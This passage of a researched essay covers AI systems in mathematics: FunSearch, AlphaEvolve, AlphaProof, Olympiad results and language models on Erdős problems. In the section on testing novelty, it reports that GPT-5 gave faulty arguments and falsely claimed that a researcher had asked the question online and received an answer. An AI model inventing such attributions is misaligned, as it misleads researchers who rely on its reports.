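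The team then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made much longer strings manageable. A set of 237,984 strings of length 24 raised the lower bound to 2.2202, closing about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, but say the new bound is still far from the upper bound.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, keeps the loop of rewriting and scoring but relaxes most of FunSearch's restrictions. FunSearch rewrote one function of up to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the newer system rewrites whole files with hundreds of lines, and that an evaluation can take hours, while FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Unlike FunSearch, it benefits from stronger language models,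 and people can add a description of the problem, equations or relevant papers to the prompt.

FunSearch's programs built an object directly, while AlphaEvolve can also develop programs that search for the object, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. A single slow call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates, with little computation for each. The winning programs are harder to interpret, although people can still study the object.

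AlphaEvolve's most publicised result came from a search program of this kind. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) ordinarily takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve started from a minimal skeleton and designed much of an optimization procedure in 15 rounds of changes. The procedure found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

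### The 67 problems

From January 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner gave AlphaEvolve a new problem every day or two. By late May they had tried 67, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the 36 matched results may have had no room for improvement.

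One problem was to make Kakeya sets, which contain at least one whole line in every direction, as small as possible. In the nine-point grid, which has three parallel lines in each of four directions, the smallest Kakeya set has seven points. Any seven points work, because the two missing points can break at most two of the three parallel lines in any direction. With only six points in the set, the three missing points form three pairs, and each pair lies on a line in only one direction. In at least one of the four directions, the missing points must therefore lie on three different lines, which leaves no whole line in that direction.

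The general problem allows more dimensions and more values per coordinate. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that produces Kakeya sets for more than one grid. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which proved that the construction works and found a formula for the size of the sets. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal proofs, then turned the argument into a proof that Lean verified. This went further than the cap set result because it included a proof covering infinitely many cases. People still posed the problem and passed the work from one system to the next.

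The human effort required varied. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, and they beat the published record on one easy problem with a few dollars' worth of language model use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer the system towards valid solutions.

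### An unexpected hypercube

A later AlphaEvolve result comes closer to the statement-and-proof reading, because its most interesting part was something nobody had asked for. It concerns the orderings of a row of numbered cards. With three cards, certain swaps lead upwards from 123 to 321. The orderings between two given ones, including those two, form a "Bruhat interval". For example, the interval from 213 to 321 contains 213, 231, 312 and 321. Two routes lead up, one through 231 and one through 312, so the interval has the shape of a square.

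In October 2025 Ellenberg, who also co-wrote the FunSearch paper, asked Wagner to have AlphaEvolve look for intervals with a large "d-invariant", roughly a measure of how complicated they are. Quanta Magazine reports that the system produced about 50 lines of code overnight. Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of two, the program shrank to about five lines. He and his colleagues studied the intervals it built and found that they formed enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of the square. Ellenberg said they had not asked for hypercubes or expected any. His colleague Geordie Williamson said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

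The computer and people share the credit much as they did for SAM's lemma. The computer produced the decisive object, but people recognised what it was and turned it into a statement. AlphaEvolve was only maximising a number, so the result does not satisfy the forecast under the statement-and-proof reading.

### Records that have since fallen

FunSearch's capacity bound remained the best known for about twenty months. In August 2025, Zhai and colleagues raised it to 2.2203 with an admissible set of 1,270,863 strings. They used *X-evolve*, which, like FunSearch, combines a language model with evolutionary search. Naslund then announced 2.22175. In November 2026, Lu proved a bound of 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*.

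| Lower bound on the capacity | Found by | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | Edel | 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell | 2023 |
| 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues, with FunSearch | 2023 |
| 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues, with *X-evolve* | 2025 |
| 2.22175 | Naslund | 2025 or 2026 |
| 2.2292 | Lu | 2026 |

Lu, an independent researcher, used small building blocks that may contain lines, which traditional constructions don't allow. Rules about how the blocks fit together ensure that the final set contains no lines. Lu's improvement on Naslund's bound is more than three times as large as FunSearch's improvement on Tyrrell's.

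The 512-point cap has lasted better. In November 2026, Holden still listed it as the record for dimension 8 and used it to build a cap of 1,104 points in dimension 9, up from the previous record of 1,082. The new cap has three layers, of 512, 80 and 512 points, and the two 512-point layers are both FunSearch's cap in different coordinates. Holden used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for exploration, coding and help with the manuscript.

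Holden's method also explains the number 512 simply. It starts from the 112-point cap in dimension 6, in which 16 points have zeros in two particular coordinates. Replacing those two coordinates with four, according to a fixed rule, gives a cap of 4 × (112 + 16) = 512 points. A classical construction could therefore have produced the cap, although nobody had published one before FunSearch found it.

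*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine test problems. The 48-multiplication method is still the baseline in Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, where the task is to find a method with 47 or fewer.

### Is this just tuned search?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted. He pointed out that nobody tells the language model what problem it is working on. It receives two functions and writes another like them, about a million times. Even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability in the model's place. On this view, people set up an evolutionary search for a particular problem, and the language model only supplied the variations.

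This criticism applies less to AlphaEvolve, because its prompts can explain the problem. But Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, still likens AlphaEvolve and similar systems to brute force, because they search a narrow space that people fixed in advance and a program checks every candidate. Liu grants that the model's choice of what to try next is a form of intuition, and that it makes otherwise hopeless searches feasible.

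The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes an experiment that tested how much FunSearch's language model mattered by replacing it with random changes to the code, such as turning an addition into a multiplication. The target was an admissible set of 3,003 strings. With the language model, two of five runs found the whole set after generating about two million programs. With random changes, every run fell at least 240 strings short, even after more than 50 million programs. The team had tuned the random changes so that they could produce some of FunSearch's best programs.

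The language model was also much quicker at the start. According to figures Davis obtained, the best run began 1,161 strings short of the target and was 468 short after 840 samples. The version with random changes needed more than a million programs to come within 800.

In the same experiments, no run found the full set when the team removed the skeleton or stopped feeding good functions back into the prompt, which shows how much depended on the human design. So FunSearch is tuned search, but the language model did a part of the work that the random changes could not do. The objection doesn't affect the verdict on the 1957 forecast, because the checklist allows any method of search, and Newell and Simon thought of discovery as selective search.

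### How the results do on the checklist

The 512-point cap meets the "digital computer" condition. People chose the problem, the skeleton and the score, but the checklist allows people to pose the problem and write the program. The skeleton contained no hint about how to pick the points, which was what had been missing. The capacity bound of 2.2202 is less clear-cut because it depended on people noticing the symmetry, a step for which Davis gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit. The earlier bound of 2.2184 is safer to credit to the computer.

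The results were also new, and they are easy to verify. Any two points of the grid determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check the cap almost instantly by going through its 130,816 pairs of points and making sure that the third point is never in the set.

Dean and Naibo express FunSearch's result as the statement that dimension 8 has a cap with more than 496 points. Displaying such a cap proves the statement. People had already asked how large a cap could be, so FunSearch meets the "discover" condition if discovering a theorem requires only finding a proof, but fails it if the statement must be found too.

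The remaining criterion is importance. DeepMind's supporters emphasized that Tao once called the cap set problem perhaps his favourite open question, but Davis points out that Tao most wanted to know how large caps can get, and that Ellenberg and Gijswijt had answered this in 2017. Their paper lowered the upper bound from 3 to about 2.756 and appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals. Sixteen extra points in dimension 8, or an extra 0.0022 on the lower bound, would be unlikely to be published there if a person had found them. *Nature* did publish FunSearch's results, but as the achievement of a new method.

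Opinions of AlphaEvolve's results are similar. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the AI researcher Mario Krenn called the paper "quite spectacular", praising the system as a whole. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results on the 67 problems in a few months. He was impressed by getting there in a day or two without being an expert. Tao described current models as good at finding "low-hanging fruit", but two of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired papers by him.

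Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, discussed another result that DeepMind had highlighted, on how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, suspected that the theoretical work behind the earlier record was more interesting than the extra sphere. He also doubted that the matrix result had much practical value, because the method has to multiply complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and each complex multiplication takes about three real multiplications.

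FunSearch's cap is therefore not important enough to fulfill the forecast. If it had been, its publication on 14 December 2023 would have fulfilled the forecast 56 years and one month late. AlphaEvolve's 23 improvements also fall short, since many minor results do not add up to an important one.

This weakness comes partly from the method. A search guided by a score finds examples, and an example can only show that a large cap exists. The more important theorems about caps set an upper limit on their size. Finding larger caps cannot prove or lower such a limit, because that requires an argument about all possible caps. In dimension 11, Holden's best cap has 5,744 points, while the proven upper bound in *The Endless Exam* (2026) is 16,857.

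*A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) describes the same imbalance in another problem. An AI search for examples had raised the lower bound only in the eighth decimal place and left the upper bound at 11/6 (about 1.8333). Lowering the upper bound to 1.8263 required new proofs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recognised in 2023 that finding proofs was outside FunSearch's scope, because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof in enough detail to guide the search.

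## Searching for formal proofs: AlphaProof and the Olympiad systems

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean. Unlike FunSearch, it can score unfinished proofs, using a neural network that estimates how many steps a proof still needs. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, just after it had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in full in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025.

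### How AlphaProof searches

The state of an unfinished proof in Lean consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A person or a program changes the state with a tactic, a short command such as "use induction" or "simplify". Suppose the goal is to show that for every n there is a prime number greater than n. One tactic that fits this goal, which Hubert and colleagues use as an illustration, is to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goals are to show that p is prime, which is immediate, and that p is greater than n. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide their difference, 1, which is impossible.

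Lean can check this argument, but the idea of using n! + 1 has to come from elsewhere. In AlphaProof, such ideas come from a network with 3 billion parameters. Given the current state of the proof, the network suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the estimate counts only the longest one. If one part needs three more steps and another needs five, the estimate should be five, not eight. This rewards the network for splitting goals into parts of similar difficulty.

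A tree search then decides which tactic to explore next. Leaving out some minor adjustments, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from the same state. Q is 1 if one step seems to be left and decreases as the estimated number of remaining steps grows. c controls how readily the search tries different tactics.

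For example, take c = 1 and N = 100. A tactic with Q = 0.8 and P = 0.5 that the search has tried 80 times scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.86. Another tactic looks worse, with Q = 0.7 and P = 0.1, but the search has tried it only four times. It scores 0.7 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.9, so the search tries it next. When a goal has split into parts, the search favors the part that looks hardest, because the proof needs every part to succeed.

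This is heuristic search in Simon's sense, but unlike the Logic Theorist, AlphaProof learned its own rules of thumb.

### Learning from 80 million problems

The team first trained the network on a large amount of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library. This was enough for the network to learn Lean but not to solve hard problems, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate more problems into Lean. It turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones, with many versions of each.

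Many of these translations were wrong. Lean experts checked a sample of 50 Olympiad problems and found that the translator had got 60% of them right, but only a third of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The errors mattered little for training, because AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem. It tried to prove or disprove each statement, Lean checked the result, and the network learned from the attempts that had worked. This kind of learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The system spent most of its effort on problems that it had not yet tried much or solved only some of the time.

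The translation and the main training together took about 180,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, or nearly 500 years of computing on a single chip.

For the hardest problems AlphaProof trains again, this time on the problem itself. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof practises on these and keeps returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helped on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

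| Computing per problem, in time on one chip | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The results in the last row took 360,000 times as much computing as those in the first, and the share of Putnam problems solved about doubled. Results differed more by subject, since with the most computing AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and in number theory but a fifth of those in combinatorics.

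### One problem from statement to checked proof

Problem 1 of the 2024 Olympiad asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so ⌊2.7⌋ is 2. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 Problems* credits the question to Colombia. It passed through these stages:

1. Experts translated the question into Lean and left a gap for the answer. The result looked roughly like this:

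   `{α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = answer`

One Olympiad problem asked for all real numbers α such that n divides the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ for every positive integer n. Gemini suggested 500 possible answers. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one, and eliminated 99% of the wrong ones. The answer "all integers", for example, fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The correct answer, the even integers, survived, and AlphaProof then trained on variants of the problem for two or three days until it found a complete proof. Lean checked the proof, and two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked it under the Olympiad's rules and gave it all seven points.

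A proof for human readers can be short. If α is an even integer 2k, the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. If α is an odd integer, the sum for n = 2 is 3α, which is odd. If α is not an integer, subtracting an even integer 2k from it changes the sum by kn(n + 1), so it is enough to consider α between −1 and 1.

If α is positive, take the first n for which nα reaches 1. All earlier terms round down to 0 and the nth rounds down to 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of n because n is at least 2. If α is negative, take the first n for which nα is below −1. All earlier terms round down to −1 and the nth rounds down to −2, so the sum is −(n + 1), which is not a multiple of n either.

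AlphaProof's proofs came without explanations. Eric Wieser, who worked on the system, said in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) that Lean experts had added the comments in the published versions. The third stage was also much less effective on Problem 6, the year's hardest, where AlphaProof refuted only 7% of the wrong answers in the time allowed.

### AlphaGeometry

In 2024 Mathlib lacked much of school geometry, including the circle inscribed in a triangle, so experts could not state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean. DeepMind used a different system, AlphaGeometry, for these problems. It pairs a language model with a deduction engine (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). The engine works out what follows from the points and lines in the problem. If it does not reach the conclusion, the language model adds something to the figure, such as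 a new point, and the engine tries again.

Liu reports that the first version of AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. Those 30 were a favourable sample. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the same version solved 53% of all the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 83% of that larger set.

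Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad was to prove that two angles in a complicated figure add up to 180°. The figure contains a triangle ABC and the centre I of its inscribed circle. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle, which created the similar triangles needed for the proof. It finished within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. David (2024), a blogger who worked through the same problem in *IMO 2024 Livesolve (Day 2)*, reports spending 25 minutes drawing the figure.

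### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Each Olympiad problem is worth seven points. In 2024 AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, the last of which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, bringing the total to 28 out of 42. That was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won.

AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the contestants. They had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved. People also translated the problems into Lean for it. This help probably made little difference to the score, since in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved. Problem 5 was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts failed to translate it on the first day, and AlphaProof never solved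 it.

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that its model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. OpenAI had not officially entered, and three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. The Olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's proofs. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in a statement quoted by Dawn that the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. He also said that the organisation could not verify how much computing the models had used or whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But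 Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this result was uninformative because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had solved before, while the sixth was much harder than any of them. A problem of intermediate difficulty would have revealed more about what the new models could do.

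The first perfect scores by AI systems came in July 2026. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 with dots-note-3.0. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of the company's three new models. Huawei reported the same score for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention.

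| Year | System | Score | Language of the proofs | Who graded them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Formal | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Ordinary | Three former medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Ordinary | Olympiad graders |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Ordinary | Olympiad graders |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | 30 | Ordinary | Olympiad graders |

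Nvidia's entry is the best documented of these, since the company released the models, the code and the proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that began with 384 attempts at each problem. Other copies of the models judged every attempt 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable. Otherwise it revised the best attempts and tried again. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30, one point above the gold threshold.

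The system's own judges and a separate panel of AI judges had both predicted about 32. Both scored the proofs of Problems 3 and 6 too high, which suggests that different AI judges can make the same mistakes. AlphaProof avoided this problem because Lean checked its proofs.

Outside the official contest, the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four leading models and reported that each scored 42. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used stricter marking, giving no points for a proof with any essential step missing. Of the five models tested, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem. None of the other four solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs with agent software.

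### Why a perfect score doesn't fulfil the forecast

Olympiad organisers already have a solution to each problem, because they need to know that it can be solved and how to mark it. No contest score can therefore meet the checklist's condition that a theorem be new. The problems aren't important theorems either, since they are written to test students.

AlphaProof meets most of the other conditions. It produced the entire proof for three problems, and both Lean and expert judges confirmed the proofs. That satisfies "digital computer", "prove" and the reading of "discover" that requires only finding a proof. It fails the reading that also requires finding the statement, because people set the problems.

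Some of the proofs may be new even though the theorems are not. Gowers was very impressed that the program had found a construction that was far from obvious. But the Logic Theorist had already found a new proof of an old theorem, and later systems did the same. Jiang and colleagues mention GPT-f, an early language model for formal proofs, which found 23 proofs short enough to replace the existing ones in a public library.

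### What the scores predicted about research

Many mathematicians doubted that contest results would carry over to research. On the day of the 2024 announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote in the Lean community's chat that the Olympiad was "child's play compared to research mathematics", where an advance can take months or years. A year later, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who was impressed by the gold-level scores but said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that there would be "world-class mathematicians" made of software within a year.

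The South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* reported one expert's optimistic view that AI was less than a year away from helping to solve open research problems.

The optimist was right. Liu reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several minor open problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in January 2026, six months after the gold-level scores. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in the plane, a result that many mathematicians thought worthy of a top journal. "Pure fantasy" was much too strong, even if one result does not make a world-class mathematician. Litt was more careful, allowing that the obstacles might soon disappear. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI arrived 16 months later.

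Olympiad results were a better sign of research ability than the sceptics thought, but a high score was a poor guide to how often a system would succeed at research. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, runs on Gemini Deep Think, which had solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, Aletheia solved four open ones without help, or less than 1% of the total. Comparing that rate with the Olympiad score is a little unfair, because the study did not select problems that could be solved in an afternoon.

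The Olympiad scores also did little to predict which subjects language models would succeed at in research. AlphaProof was worst at combinatorics, solving neither of the two combinatorics problems in 2024, yet language models had many of their first research successes in that field. One reason may be that combinatorics questions are often easy to state in ordinary language but awkward to state in Lean, so switching to ordinary language removed a difficulty unrelated to the mathematics.

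Hubert and colleagues also point out that contest problems use a fixed stock of familiar concepts, whereas research often requires new ones and some sense of what is interesting. Their system had no way of acquiring that sense, because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct.

### Formal proofs of open problems

A formal prover can attempt an open problem in the same way as a contest problem. Unlike EQP, AlphaProof looks for a disproof as well as a proof, so it can settle false statements as well as true ones.

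The greatest danger is a mistranslated statement. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. The equation "a − b + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers, since 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, not 2. A prover would refute it immediately, and a careless reader might think a rule of ordinary arithmetic had been disproved.

Hubert and colleagues had to correct such mistakes in a standard set of test problems, where some statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions are especially misleading because anything follows from them, so the prover succeeds without doing any of the intended mathematics. AlphaProof could still use a wrong translation as a training exercise, but a wrong translation of an open problem can produce a false claim of success.

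Jiang and colleagues conclude that a formal proof shows only that the formal statement is true. People still have to establish that the statement matches the original problem, that nobody had solved the problem before, and that the result matters. Lean cannot help with the last two, which are the "new" and "important" conditions of the checklist.

Formal provers improved quickly after AlphaProof, which solved 56% of the Putnam problems it was tested on when given the most computing. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold level on the 2025 Olympiad problems by combining a formal search like AlphaProof's with reasoning in ordinary language.

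Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced formal proofs for open Erdős problems, but the system that produces a formal proof has not always found the argument itself. For the January 2026 problems, Liu credits the proofs to GPT-5.2 Pro and their translation into Lean to Aristotle. One of them, problem 397, failed the test for "new" because it had been a question in a 2012 selection exam for China's Olympiad team. Another, problem 728, was open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it. On the proof-only reading, it passes every test in the checklist except importance and the deadline.

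Deep Think and AlphaProof had divided the work on Kakeya sets in the same way. Other projects have used agents to formalize theorems that mathematicians had already proved. Two experts used Numina-Lean-Agent to formalize the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and one mathematician spent ten days guiding the formalization of a result in mathematical physics. Wang had expected such work to come before machine proofs of new theorems, but EQP proved the Robbins conjecture decades before any program could turn a mathematician's written proof into a formal one.

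## Language models on open problems, from literature search to new proofs

Language models that write in ordinary language can work on a problem without anyone translating it into Lean, but Lean doesn't check each step of their proofs. In 2025 mathematicians and amateurs began trying such models on open problems, especially those posed by Erdős. The models soon produced correct proofs, but it was often hard to tell whether they were new.

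### Drafting, checking and repairing

The usual method is a loop in which a model drafts a proof, a second pass or a person checks it for errors, and the model repairs or drops the draft. Liam Price, an amateur who dropped out of college, did this by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he asked a chatbot for a solution, gave it to a fresh copy to check, and repeated this until a solution seemed to hold up. Price and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier. DeepMind's agent Aletheia automates this kind of loop.

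The loop can miss a false step that looks plausible. Christian Coester of Oxford University asked GPT-5 about a rule for staying inside a shrinking convex region of the plane. Each time the region shrinks, you move to the point in it closest to where you began. Coester asked whether the total distance you travel must stay within π/2 if the first region is a disc of radius 1 around your starting point. GPT-5 took 16 minutes to find a sequence of regions that makes the distance as long as you like. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the construction was right but GPT-5's argument for one of its properties was wrong. Coester replaced that argument with a correct one-line argument.

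That error did no harm because an expert was checking. Price admits to knowing too little mathematics to verify the solutions and relies on Barreto to find people who can. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked but no human has read.

A system can also give a correct proof of the wrong statement. Erdős stated problem 124 on Bloom's list in three papers, but left out an essential assumption in two of them. Without it, the answer follows from a known result. Nobody noticed this until late 2025, when Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's system Aristotle on the problem and it proved the easy version within hours.

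### What "open" means on Bloom's list

Erdős scattered his problems across more than 1,500 papers and many letters, often with a cash prize. In early 2023 Bloom began collecting them for his own use, and put the list on a website. By 31 October 2025 the list had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were marked "open".

A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Bloom notes in a disclaimer that the label "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that there may be papers he doesn't know about. Two contributors to the GPT-5 case studies, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, take "open" to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on what is now problem 490 before discovering that a 1976 paper with the generic title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved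 it.

Other lists have the same difficulty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a question in group theory after a second review found the answer in the literature.

### The ten "solved" problems of October 2025

Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 to search for a published solution to each problem marked "open", and it found solutions to ten. Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

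Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

The searches were still impressive. Problem 1043 concerns the set of points z in the complex plane where a polynomial f(z), with leading coefficient 1, has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether this set always has a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. For f(z) = z, the set is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow has length 2 in every direction. In 1961 Christian Pommerenke gave an example whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction, so the answer is no. He mentioned it in a brief remark between two theorems,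 and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. It was overlooked even in the published review of the 1961 paper. GPT-5 found the remark, then translated and explained the German proofs.

Another solution, to problem 515, was in a paper that doesn't mention Erdős or his question and uses different vocabulary, so an ordinary search would probably have missed it.

### How to test whether a proof is new

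The October episode shows that listing a problem as open is poor evidence that a solution meets the checklist's "new" condition. A thorough search by a language model that finds no earlier solution is better evidence. Bloom, Terence Tao and others soon began posting such failed searches on the site, and Bubeck and colleagues describe a failed search as a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print.

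However, a model's proof isn't necessarily new just because it cites no one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years about a question equivalent to this one. Take n points and draw several graphs on them, each consisting of lines between some of the pairs. How many graphs do you need so that every group of two or more points contains an odd number of lines from at least one graph? For three points, a single triangle is enough, since each pair contains one line and the whole group contains three. For four points, one graph isn't enough, because it would have to join every pair, giving the whole group six lines, which is an even number.

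GPT-5 first gave a wrong answer and a series of faulty arguments for it. It also falsely stated that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a website and received that answer. Eventually it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 graphs, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers themselves showed that this number is enough. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound. When they asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro about the question, it named Alon's paper.

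Barreto and Price made a similar mistake with problem 333. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof, believing that a language model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely by itself for the first time. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price had more success in January with problem 728, but problem 397 turned out to be the old Chinese exam question.

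Lean can't show whether a proof's techniques are new. Jiang and colleagues mention a tool that looks for those techniques in a dated collection of formal proofs, but failing to find them there doesn't prove that they are new. The practical test is to search with a model, publish the proof where specialists will see it, and wait, though the result will always be provisional.

### Problem 848

The best documented new proof of late 2025 is the solution of problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke describe in the GPT-5 case studies. The problem is to find how large a set of whole numbers from 1 to N can be if ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for every a and b in the set, including when a = b.

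The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 (7, 32, 57 and so on) form such a set, because ab + 1 is always a multiple of 25. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 = 225 = 9 × 25. Numbers with remainder 7 make up 4% of all numbers. The numbers with remainder 18 work in the same way. The conjecture was that for large N no such set is larger than the set of numbers with remainder 7.

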